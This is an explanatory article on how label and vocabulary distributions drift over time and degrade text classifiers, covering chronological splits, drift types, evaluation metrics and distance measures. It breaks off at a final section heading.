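# How label and vocabulary distributions drift over years and degrade text classifiers, and how the drift is measured

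## What changes when text data ages

Text classification is the task of assigning documents to predefined categories, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, matching a law to the policy areas it touches, or sorting a reader's comment into "publish" or "reject". Most text classifiers learn from examples. People label a few thousand documents, and an algorithm searches for patterns that connect wording with labels. In a simple system, every word gets a weight, and a document's score is the sum of its words' weights. Newer systems either adjust a language model trained on large amounts of general text to fit the labelled examples, or skip that step and prompt a large language model for the label. All of these systems depend on associations between words and labels that held in the documents they learned from.

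A text classifier is trained on documents from a particular period and then used on later ones. By then some labels have become rarer and others more common, writers use new words, and a few old words have changed meaning. These are all forms of temporal drift, which is any change over time in the joint distribution of texts and labels. How much drift degrades a classifier varies greatly from task to task.

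### Random and chronological splits

Developers test a classifier by comparing its output with human labels on documents kept out of training, usually chosen at random. A random split gives a fair estimate of performance on other documents from the same period, but it is a poor guide to performance on later ones, because the same events and catchphrases appear in both the training and test documents. If readers spent one March arguing about a cabinet minister, the classifier is trained on most of that argument and tested on the rest. A chronological split uses earlier documents for training and later ones for testing, which matches how classifiers are used in practice.

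Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how older training data affects a classifier, using comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They tested two classifiers on comments from the last eight months. One was trained only on comments from before those months, and the other on an equally large random sample of the whole period that excluded the test comments. The classifier trained on the random sample had an F1 (a score between 0 and 1, explained below) of 0.632, and the one trained on older comments had 0.590. Only about a third of the random sample came from the test months, so the gap might have been wider if all of it had.

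*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) also found that random splits overestimate performance on a range of language tasks, and *It's about Time* (2023) found the same for every rumour detection model it tested. Gorman and Bedrick argued for random splits in 2019 because the ranking of competing systems can change when they are tested on splits other than a field's standard one. That is a good reason to distrust a single split, but not much of a reason to ignore dates. Random and chronological splits measure different things, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, and anyone deploying a classifier needs the chronological result, which shows how it performs on data newer than its training data.

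A chronological split can also hold the label mix constant. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted abusive and harmless posts by date separately, then took the earliest 70% of each for training and the latest 15% of each for testing. The training and test sets then contain the same share of abuse, so a change in that share cannot explain a drop in performance. The test is less realistic, however, because it no longer has the real stream's label mix, and its abusive and harmless posts may come from somewhat different dates.

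### The kinds of drift

Write X for a text and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability that a document picked from the stream is that text with that label. It factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In the first line, we pick a text and then ask how likely each label is for it. In the second, we pick a label and then a text that carries it. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the first form suits problems where the input causes the label, and the second suits problems where the label causes the input. An abuse filter fits both cases, since a hostile intention produces the post and a moderator's reading of the post produces the label.

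Label drift is a change in the label proportions, P(Y). If 20% of a newspaper's comments are abusive during an election campaign and 10% are a few months later, the label proportions have drifted, regardless of what the comments contain.

The label shift assumption is stronger. It holds that only the proportions have changed while P(X|Y) has stayed the same: there is less abuse after the election, but an abusive comment picked at random reads just like one from the campaign. Many methods for estimating the new proportions without new labels rely on this, and it is easy to violate. Suppose abuse fell because insults against the candidates dried up while racist abuse carried on. Racist posts now make up more of the abusive class, so P(X|Y) has changed too. González and colleagues make the point generally. When a class lumps together hidden subclasses and only one of them grows or shrinks, the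 label proportions move and the assumption fails. (They call a change that does satisfy it "prior probability shift". Other authors write label shift, target shift or global drift.)

Vocabulary drift is a change in what words or tokens appear in texts and how often. In the German newspaper's comments, Justen and colleagues counted "corona" 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. Such a change in wording does not show whether the texts' correct labels have changed as well.

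In covariate shift, by definition, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), does not. Statisticians call the inputs "covariates". González and colleagues give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Longer tweets became more common, but the new limit did not change how favourable a given remark about a politician was.

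Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same text deserves a different label than before. It can happen because words change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult, so calling somebody a gammon is now abusive. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hate terms annotated by sense, covers more than a century of such usage. Institutional decisions can cause concept drift too. Justen and colleagues suggest that a newspaper's managers might raise the threshold for restricting comments, in which case moderators would accept comments they previously rejected, even though no word had changed meaning.

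Label shift can also change P(Y|X), which makes it easy to confuse with concept drift. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of abusive posts and 1% of harmless ones, and these rates never change. When 20% of posts are abusive, a post with the phrase is abusive with probability 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.008), or about 71%. When only 10% are abusive, the probability is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.009), or about 53%. P(Y|X) has changed even though the label shift assumption holds exactly and neither the phrase nor the moderators' standards have changed. Concept drift should therefore be identified by whether the same text deserves a different label, not by a change in P(Y|X) alone.

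When every text's label is certain from the text itself, a change in label proportions alters neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X), so it counts as both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift. In practice, the distinction often depends on an assumption about how the data were generated. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, in its setting, the two kinds of shift cannot be distinguished from data alone.

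Researchers also define concept drift differently. Justen and colleagues use the term for any change in the joint distribution, calling it "real" if P(Y|X) changes and "virtual" if it does not, and they classify a changed share of abusive comments as "virtual". *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) uses "temporal concept drift" for label proportions that change over time. Limiting the term to changes in P(Y|X) seems more useful, because it identifies the case where, as González and colleagues argue, a classifier has to learn again, possibly from new labelled examples.

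Class imbalance means unequal label proportions within one period, and it can persist for years without any drift. Moderators at the German newspaper rejected roughly one comment in fifteen, which is a severe imbalance. Label drift would mean that this share rose or fell from one period to the next.

### Why the changes arrive together

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens* that these kinds of drift rarely occur in isolation. One event can change what people write about, whom they attack and how often they do it. "Gammon" acquired a new meaning, a new topic and a negative tone at the same time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not try to separate such effects in their experiments.

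Jin and colleagues studied English tweets from 2013 to 2016 that human annotators had checked for sexism and racism. In the earlier tweets, the word most strongly correlated with abuse was "sexist". In the later ones it was "kat", the name of a contestant on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, followed closely by the show's hashtag. Word counts had changed as new names entered the vocabulary, and so had most of the content labelled abusive. The annotators knew the programme and could recognise hostility towards its contestants as sexist. A model trained on data without those names tended to classify such tweets as harmless.

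Some of this drift may be an artefact of how the dataset was built. The show's hashtag was one of the search terms used to collect tweets, and tweets collected with more general terms might have shown a gentler change.

### How to score a classifier

Take an abuse filter and 1,000 posts from a single period, 200 of them abusive. Prevalence, the share of documents that carry a label, is therefore 20% for abuse. Comparing the filter's decisions with the true labels gives a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of truth and prediction:

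| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 false positives | 720 true negatives | 800 |

All the scores below except the last, AUC, come from these four numbers.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (abusive posts that the filter catches) | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| Specificity (harmless posts that it leaves alone) | 720 / 800 | 0.90 |
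| Precision (flagged posts that really are abusive) | 160 / 240 | 0.667 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions) | 880 / 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of recall and specificity) | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 |
| F1 for abuse (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 320 / 440 | 0.727 |
| F1 for harmless posts | 1,440 / 1,560 | 0.923 |
| Macro F1 (plain mean of the two F1 values) | (0.727 + 0.923) / 2 | 0.825 |
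| Micro F1 (all decisions pooled first) | 880 / 1,000 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to understand, but also the most misleading. A filter that let every post through would be right 80% of the time here without catching anything. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a filter can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

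Recall looks only at the abusive posts and specificity only at the harmless ones. The other scores in the table combine the two groups, and Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write several of them as functions of recall R, specificity S and prevalence π:

accuracy = πR + (1 − π)S

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)(1 − S)]

F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)(1 − S)]

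balanced accuracy = (R + S) / 2

With π = 0.2, R = 0.8 and S = 0.9, these formulas reproduce the values in the table. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses the same three numbers in its example of an imbalanced problem. Prevalence appears in every formula except the last, so F1 for abuse can change even when the filter has not.

The choice between macro and micro averaging matters most when there are many labels. Macro averaging computes a score for each label and weights all labels equally, however rare. Micro averaging pools the decisions first, so common labels dominate. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro F1 equals accuracy when each document has exactly one label, because every mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, which makes pooled precision and recall equal. Micro F1 and accuracy can differ when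 a document can have several labels. Chalkidis and Søgaard sorted British laws into 69 topics of very unequal size. On a random split, their classifier reached a micro F1 of 78.2 out of 100 but a macro F1 of only 45.6, because it handled the common topics reasonably well and many of the rare ones badly.

"Macro F1" also refers to two different formulas, which makes papers harder to compare. The usual one averages the F1 values of the labels, as in the table. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the abuse filter this gives 0.828 instead of 0.825, but Opitz notes that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 values in proportion to each label's prevalence, which gives 0.884 here.

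AUC cannot be computed from the four counts alone. Most classifiers give each post a score and flag the posts above some threshold, and moving the threshold trades recall against specificity. AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) for every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the classes, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The abuse filter's counts come from a single threshold and give only one point on the curve, so its AUC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

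## How label proportions change, and how the change is measured

Label drift is the easiest kind of temporal drift to spot, because anyone with dated, labelled documents can count the labels in each period and compare their shares. Working out why the shares changed is harder, but it matters because the cause often determines whether the texts within each label changed too.

### Why label proportions change

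Some labels become common because of events. Araújo (2008), in *Efeitos temporais em classificação de textos*, plotted the yearly share of each subject in MedLine, a library of medical articles. The subject "Aids" includes articles from 1973 onwards but became significant only after 1985. Doctors first described the disease in 1981, so the oldest articles were presumably labelled later. Chalkidis and Søgaard write that policy changes, conflicts and pandemics alter the topics of legal and biomedical documents.

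An event can also change the mix of labels within days. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) compares the sentiment of Bangla texts across five phases of Bangladesh's July 2024 uprising, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Seven of the ten pairs of phases differed negligibly, and the largest differences clustered around the end of an internet blackout. Cohen's d can miss polarisation. If equal numbers of positive and negative posts replaced neutral ones, the average would stay the same and d would be zero.

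Label proportions also change when different people start writing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects complaints about financial companies and groups them by product, such as mortgages or credit cards. In *When Complaints Became Credit Reports*, Poleg used the bureau's public database to calculate that credit reporting accounted for 2.6% of complaints in 2012 and 88.4% in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives 88% for 2025, although its figure is based on 6.6 million complaints and Poleg's on 5.4 million. The public database leaves out some complaints, including those that companies returned as suspected fraud.

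The bureau received only about 352,400 complaints in 2019, and it says that credit-repair firms and others are misusing the system. It also points to AI tools that act on people's behalf and to new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. The label shift assumption probably fails here, because the texts within the credit-reporting label are likely to have changed along with their number. A complaint that a firm files in bulk is unlikely to read like one from an individual.

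A label's share can also fall while its count rises. By Poleg's figures, complaints about everything other than credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in 2012 to 626,000 in 2025, while their share of all complaints fell from 97.4% to 11.6%.

Changes in how an organisation collects documents can have similar effects. The CFPB has revised its complaint portal, partly to remind people to take a dispute to the credit reporting agency first. If the reminders work, the share of credit-reporting complaints will fall even if credit reports contain as many errors as before. Changes in how people annotate documents can also alter label proportions. If a newspaper's moderators become more tolerant, for example, this concept drift lowers the share of rejected comments.

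Sometimes the categories themselves change. Araújo gives an example from the subject scheme of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 1964, information retrieval and artificial intelligence both belonged to "Applications". A later version puts information retrieval under "Information Systems" and artificial intelligence under "Computing Methodologies". Suppose "Applications" held 30% of papers, and a new scheme splits it into two labels with 20% and 10%. The label shares have changed a lot, even though the mix of papers is the same. Merging the two new labels before comparing the years removes this false drift. Poleg did something like this by combining all product labels that begin with "Credit reporting", but warns that product definitions can change over time. Merging is enough when a category splits cleanly, but if a revision moves only part of one category into another, somebody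 has to relabel the old documents.

### Four distances between label mixes

Let pᵢ be the share of label i in one period and qᵢ its share in another. Suppose the ratio of two labels changes from 2:1 to 1:2, so p = (2/3, 1/3) and q = (1/3, 2/3).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new shares, weighted by the old ones:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

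For the example, KL is (2/3) ln 2 + (1/3) ln(1/2), or about 0.231 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two periods generally changes KL, although it doesn't here. KL is infinite if a label has a positive share in p and a zero share in q, which happens whenever a label appears or vanishes between the periods and p is the period that has it. Adding a small constant to every share avoids the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on the constant.

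Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both mixes with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so it stays finite even when a label appears in only one of the periods compared. In the example, it is 0.057 nats. Some software returns the square root instead, which would be 0.238, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.

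Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation in the example is 1/3, which means that at least a third of the documents would need a different label to turn the old mix into the new one. The sum has to include every label. If the proportions of three labels move from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/8, 3/8), the first label's proportion stays the same, but the total variation is 1/8.

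Total variation treats every swap of labels as equally large. That is a poor fit for star ratings, where moving from five stars to four is a smaller change than moving from five to one. Wasserstein distance takes such differences into account. It is the lowest possible cost of turning one mix into the other:

W(p, q) = min Σ tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here tᵢⱼ is the share of documents moved from label i to label j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between those labels. If 10% of reviews move from five stars to four, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and if they move from five to one, it is 0.4. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases. The two measures are equal when every pair of labels is one unit apart.

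For topics such as "health" and "transport", somebody has to choose the distances between labels, and the result depends on that choice. The Wasserstein distance is also easy to compute wrongly. The one-dimensional function in SciPy, a Python library, takes label positions as values and the proportions as weights. Given only the two lists of proportions, it treats them as unordered samples and returns zero for the change from 2:1 to 1:2.

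The table shows the measures for the example and for the CFPB complaints, using Poleg's shares and two labels, "credit reporting" and "everything else".

| Measure | 2:1 to 1:2 | Complaints, 2012 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, earlier mix as p (nats) | 0.231 | 1.98 |
| KL, later mix as p (nats) | 0.231 | 2.87 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.057 | 0.449 |
| Total variation | 0.333 | 0.858 |
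| Wasserstein, labels one unit apart | 0.333 | 0.858 |

None of these measures uses the texts, so none can test the label shift assumption. They also change little when a rare label's share changes. Tripling a label's share from 0.1% to 0.3% adds at most 0.002 to total variation, although macro F1 weights all labels equally.

When documents can have several labels, the labels' prevalences can add up to more than 1, so they may not form a distribution. Dividing each label's count by the total number of label assignments gives a distribution, but loses the average number of labels per document. If indexers started giving every law twice as many topics in the same proportions, each topic's prevalence would double, but the distribution would not change.

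An imbalance ratio measures how unevenly documents are spread across labels. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) reports a ratio of 50.1 for English-language EU laws, meaning that the most common label has about 50 times as many documents as the rarest. The ratio can't replace a distance between label distributions, because it stays at 2 when the proportions of two labels change from 2:1 to 1:2.

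Recent studies of text classifiers often mention label drift without quantifying it. Holzinger and Colletti note that the subject mix of scientific preprints shifted between 2000 and 2025, but report no distance between the label distributions. *TARDIS* (Shin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports severe label shifts in two tasks: identifying the AI conference that published a paper and identifying the political party of a tweet's author. In its third task, identifying a news article's publisher, the labels are balanced in every year. Publishers rarely produce articles in such steady proportions, so the balance probably reflects how the articles were sampled.

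### Small samples and random baselines

Two samples from an unchanged stream almost never have exactly the same label shares, and none of these distances can be negative. Chance differences therefore don't cancel out, and the measured distance is nearly always above zero. With K equally common labels and two large samples of n documents each, the average total variation without any drift is approximately:

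√((K − 1) / (πn))

Araújo's ACM collection has eleven subjects and only 441 papers from 1980. If the subjects were equally common, two samples of that size would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.085 on average, even without drift. MedLine has seven subjects and at least 34,755 articles in every year, so the average distance would be at most about 0.007. A distance of 0.05 would be strong evidence of drift in MedLine but unremarkable in the ACM collection.

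*ChronoCulture* (2026) estimates this noise by simulation, using survey answers instead of document labels. For each pair of survey years, the simulation drew two samples of 500 respondents from the older answers, as if the answers had not changed, and measured the distance between them. This was repeated 200 times, and the median distance was 0.016. The benchmark treats differences below 0.03 as stable because sampling alone can produce them.

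A random split provides a similar baseline from the documents themselves. We shuffle the documents, divide them into training and test sets of the same sizes as in the chronological split, and measure the distance between the two label mixes. Both sets contain documents from every year, so any distance between them is sampling noise. A single shuffle may give an unusually large or small distance, so we repeat it a few hundred times to get the range to expect without drift. If the distance for the chronological split exceeds nearly all of these, the label mix has very probably changed.

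Baselines also help in judging whether a distance is large. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between the labels of a group of language models and those of human annotators was 0.49, compared with an average of 0.45 between the humans themselves and 0.75 for a randomised baseline. With broader labels, the distance between models and humans fell to 0.32. These figures compare annotators rather than years, but a distance between two years should be judged against similar baselines, and it also depends on how finely the scheme divides the labels.

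### Label distance and lost performance

Chalkidis and Søgaard used random splits as a baseline in 2022 and also recorded how much performance their classifiers lost. They worked with three collections:

- UK-LEX contains 36,500 British laws, with topics that the researchers extracted and clustered by hand. The training laws date from 1975–2002 and the test laws from 2008–2018.
- EUR-LEX contains 65,000 EU laws, which the EU's Publications Office tagged using its thesaurus, EuroVoc. Training covers 1958–2010 and testing 2012–2016.
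- BIOASQ contains 100,000 biomedical articles tagged with the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine. Training runs up to 2015 and testing covers 2018–2020.

Each collection has a small set of broad labels and a larger set of narrower ones. For each collection and label set, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of the language model BERT on a random split and on a chronological one. The paper is mainly about training algorithms that handle rare labels better, but these results come from standard training. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the training and test labels in each split, and reported the chronological distance as a multiple of the random one.

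| Collection | Labels used | Label distance, as a multiple of random | Micro F1, random to chronological | Macro F1, random to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOASQ | 16 | 29 | 86.5 to 86.0 | 75.9 to 74.9 |
| EUR-LEX | 20 | 9 | 86.8 to 79.3 | 76.5 to 64.4 |
| UK-LEX | 18 | 8 | 89.3 to 80.4 | 87.5 to 75.3 |
| EUR-LEX | 100 | 7 | 77.6 to 68.4 | 49.8 to 40.4 |
| UK-LEX | 69 | 5 | 78.2 to 69.2 | 45.6 to 36.6 |
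| BIOASQ | 112 | 5 | 71.9 to 68.6 | 48.2 to 47.1 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 66.7 instead of 69.2 for UK-LEX with 69 labels, which would make that loss 11.5 points instead of 9.0.)

The ratio of chronological to random label distance did not predict how far micro F1 fell. BIOASQ with 16 labels had the largest ratio, 29, but its micro F1 fell by only half a point. UK-LEX with 18 labels had a ratio of 8 and lost 8.9 points.

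A multiple can be large just because its denominator, the random-split distance, is small. Suppose one collection has a random distance of 0.002 and a chronological distance of 0.058, while another has 0.02 and 0.16. The first has a multiple of 29 and the second only 8, although the label mix changed far more in the second. These distances are invented, because Chalkidis and Søgaard report only the multiples. They also don't say how far apart they placed the labels when computing the Wasserstein distance. *SEROA* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, subtracts the random-split distance instead of dividing by it. In the example, that gives 0.056 for the first collection and 0.14 for the second, correctly showing that the second changed more.

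Sample size explains only part of the gap between the ratios of 29 and 8. BIOASQ has larger training and test sets than UK-LEX, so its random distance, the denominator, should be smaller. But if the random splits were the same sizes as the chronological ones, the noise in UK-LEX would be only about 1.2 times as large as in BIOASQ. The rest of the gap could come from greater label drift in BIOASQ, or from a random split whose training and test label proportions happened to match unusually well.

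The number of labels matters more. The same BIOASQ articles have a multiple of 29 with 16 labels and 5 with 112. By the formula for total variation above, going from 16 to 112 labels increases the noise about 2.7 times, which would cut a multiple of 29 to roughly 11 if the chronological distance stayed the same. The formula is only a rough guide here because each article has several labels and some labels are more common than others. Still, such a large fall is a good reason not to compare multiples across label sets.

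A measure of label drift cannot predict the loss in performance by itself, because a chronological split changes the texts as well as the label mix. The time gap was also longer for UK-LEX, whose test laws came 6 to 16 years after the training period ended, compared with about 3 to 5 years for BIOASQ.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that BIOASQ lost little because it had more training data and plenty of examples of most labels. The amount of data alone does not convincingly explain the difference, since EUR-LEX had 55,000 training documents to BIOASQ's 80,000 and still lost 7.5 points with its smaller label set. Having enough examples of each label is a more plausible explanation, but with 112 labels BIOASQ's macro F1 was only 48.2 even on the random split, so the classifier handled many labels badly and still lost just 1.1 points over time. Perhaps the biomedical texts within each label changed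 less, though the experiment did not test this.

However, a change in the label mix can reduce accuracy by itself. Araújo took documents from two subjects in a single year and built equally large sets in which one subject made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the documents. In both the ACM and MedLine collections, a classifier trained on the 75% mix became less accurate as the mix in the test documents moved further from 75%. Some of that fall may be arithmetic, because a classifier trained mostly on one subject tends to have higher recall for that subject. Its overall accuracy then drops when that subject becomes rarer, even if its recall for each subject stays the same.

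## How vocabulary changes, and how the change is measured

Distances between label mixes don't measure changes in the texts, which can be large even when the label mix stays the same. New technical terms replace older ones, names enter and leave the news, writers adopt new styles, and language models now write a growing share of text. Each of these changes affects word counts differently, so a measure of vocabulary drift that detects one well may barely detect another.

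### New words, bursts and changed meanings

Replacement can be slow. D'hondt, Verberne and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with temporal variation in patent categorization*, give the example of H04M, the international patent category for telephonic communication. In the 1970s a typical patent in it might describe an answering machine with a cassette deck, magnetic tape and buttons. In 2012 it might describe a smartphone with a camera and a touch screen. Inventors still patent answering machines, but digital ones, which share few components with the old kind. The label has stayed the same while most of the objects under it have changed. (D'hondt and colleagues call this "concept drift", a term they also apply to changes in the size of categories.)

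One study measured how fast patent terms turn over by taking 15,000 English abstracts from each year between 1981 and 2004 and recording when each term first appeared in a category. In "Basic Electric Elements", a large category of stable size, about 28% of a year's terms appeared in every year and about 20% were new. Few of the new terms came back in later years, and 71% of those from 2004 occurred only once. The 20% therefore overstates how fast the language of patents changes, because a rare old word counts as new if the earlier samples missed it. In growing categories, new terms tended to add to the old ones rather than replace them.

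Other words arrive suddenly and fade. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, sampled Reddit comments from every month between March 2017 and February 2020. One of the word fragments they tracked was "ugh", which ends the surname of Brett Kavanaugh, whom the US Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court in October 2018. The fragment occurred in a name in none of the 2017 test sets, in 107 of 5,000 comments in September 2018, and in at most nine comments a month after December 2018. Comparing only September 2017 with September 2019 would have missed almost all of this rise and fall.

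Some changes also reverse every year. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that small language models, each fine-tuned on one month of news, did best on that month but also relatively well on the same month in other years. Comparing December with the following June therefore mixes seasonal and lasting change, which is a good reason to compare the same month across years.

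Word counts don't show when a word changes meaning, since "gammon" is spelled the same whether it refers to ham or to a person. To detect such changes, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers with which a language model represents a word in its context. If a word's embeddings in new texts lie far from its embeddings in old ones, its use has probably changed. But embeddings can also differ because they come from different models. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained a separate model on each year of a Twitter collection and compared each year's embedding of a phrase with the first year's. For "@realDonaldTrump great", the similarity fell from 0.85 in 2014 to 0.52 in 2020. The phrase occurred in only one of the years, so the steady fall must come from changes in the models and isn't evidence that people started using the phrase differently.

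### Style and machine-written text

Style can change while the subject stays the same. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied nearly 640,000 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They fitted a trend line to each feature of the writing and let its slope change in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In all four fields, words began to lengthen faster and the grammatical structure of sentences became shallower. The word "across" kept growing more common. Use of "delve" rose sharply and then fell, so its change in slope was not statistically significant.

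Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths. For each word in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share q of the 2024 abstracts, and compared it with the actual share p in two ways:

frequency gap: δ = p − q

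frequency ratio: r = p / q

The ratio highlights changes in rare words, and the gap those in common ones. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.009, while one that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 0.1. In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28, and "potential" had a gap of 0.052. Kobak and colleagues counted 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The pandemic's excess words were almost all about its subject matter, such as "remdesivir", whereas those of 2024 were almost all stylistic.

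Kobak and colleagues grouped style words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The figure is a lower bound because many processed abstracts contain none of the marker words. The estimate depends on the excess coming from direct use of language models. The method cannot separate this from researchers picking up the same words themselves, though Kobak and colleagues expect that effect to be much smaller. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies the method to another field and estimates 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. The common words that best separated 2024 from 2022 included "employ" and "utilize", but the best set for 2025 had "offer", "demonstrate" and "insight" instead, so a fixed list of marker words soon goes out of date.

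The change is larger on the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran detectors on 5.1 million pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as small business sites, and 11.6% on the most connected ones. Because adoption is uneven, this drift can reach some labels well before others. Kobak and colleagues found lower bounds of about 20% in computational fields and about 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, so if a classifier sorts papers by field or journal, the new style would appear mostly under certain labels.

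### Counting shared and unseen words

Suppose that a hundred words from telephone patents of 1980 and a hundred from 2012 had the following counts, which are invented:

| Word | 1980 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| call | 40 | 40 |
| phone | 30 | 30 |
| tape | 20 | 0 |
| button | 10 | 10 |
| screen | 0 | 15 |
| app | 0 | 5 |

A simple measure is the overlap between the most frequent terms of each period. The top three are "call", "phone" and "tape" in 1980 and "call", "phone" and "screen" in 2012, so the overlap is 67%. It would be 100% for the top two and 75% for the top four, so an overlap means little without the length of the list. The measure is easy to interpret and fairly insensitive to rare words, but it ignores changes in the frequency of words that stay on the list. If "phone" fell from 30 to 16, the top three would not change.

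The Jaccard index uses the whole vocabulary. It divides the number of words that occur in both periods by the number that occur in either, which gives 3/6 = 0.5 here. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) tabulates the vocabulary overlap for every pair of periods, which shows whether distant periods share fewer words than adjacent ones.

The rate of unseen words counts only words that are new to the classifier, either as a share of distinct words or as a share of the running text. Two of the five distinct words of 2012, or 40%, are missing from the 1980 vocabulary, but they make up only 20 of the 100 words in the running text, or 20%. The gap is usually much wider in real collections because most new words are rare. Neither version captures the disappearance of "tape", which leaves the classifier with a useless weight but no unknown word.

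Alkhalifa and colleagues propose a familiarity score. With U as the training vocabulary and V as the test vocabulary, it divides the number of shared words by the number of test words that are missing from training:

familiarity(U, V) = |U ∩ V| / |V − U|

A classifier trained on 1980 texts and tested on 2012 texts has a familiarity of 3/2 = 1.5. In the other direction, only "tape" is unseen, so the score is 3. This asymmetry is useful because training on old texts and testing on new ones is a different problem from the reverse. But the score adds no information to the rate of unseen distinct words. If that rate is u, familiarity is (1 − u)/u, so a rate of 40% always gives 1.5. When few words are unseen, small changes in the rate produce large changes in the score. Going from 2% to 1% roughly doubles it, from 49 to 99. The score has no finite value when every test word is familiar.

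All of these vocabulary measures depend on sample size, because rare words make up most of any large vocabulary and two samples from the same month will contain different ones. Röttger and Pierrehumbert compared 50,000 comments from each of five political forums over the same three years, and the Jaccard index for any two forums was only between 0.42 and 0.48. Between a forum and paragraphs from books, it was 0.33 or 0.34. A value of 0.45 between two years of comments could therefore look like a large change when there was little. As with labels, the remedy is to compare samples of equal size and measure the same distance on random splits.

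### Unseen words and unfamiliar tokens

Most current language models avoid unseen words by using a tokeniser that splits text into pieces from a fixed list, which has about 30,500 entries for BERT and 50,000 for GPT-2. A common word is usually a single piece, and a rarer one is split into several. BERT's tokeniser could build "Kavanaugh" from pieces already on its list, so the rate of unseen tokens in September 2018 was zero.

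BERT still had to predict those pieces in sentences unlike any in its training data. Röttger and Pierrehumbert hid some of the tokens in political comments and had two versions of BERT predict them. One version was trained further on news comments from the same month, and the other on news comments from the whole three years. Names made up less than 5% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37% of the first version's advantage. "Moscow" was also among the most improved tokens. It is an old and common word, but in August 2019 it was used in an unusual way, as part of "Moscow Mitch", a nickname for a US senator. A vocabulary check would not have flagged it, whether it used whole words or pieces.

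### Divergence, embeddings and perplexity

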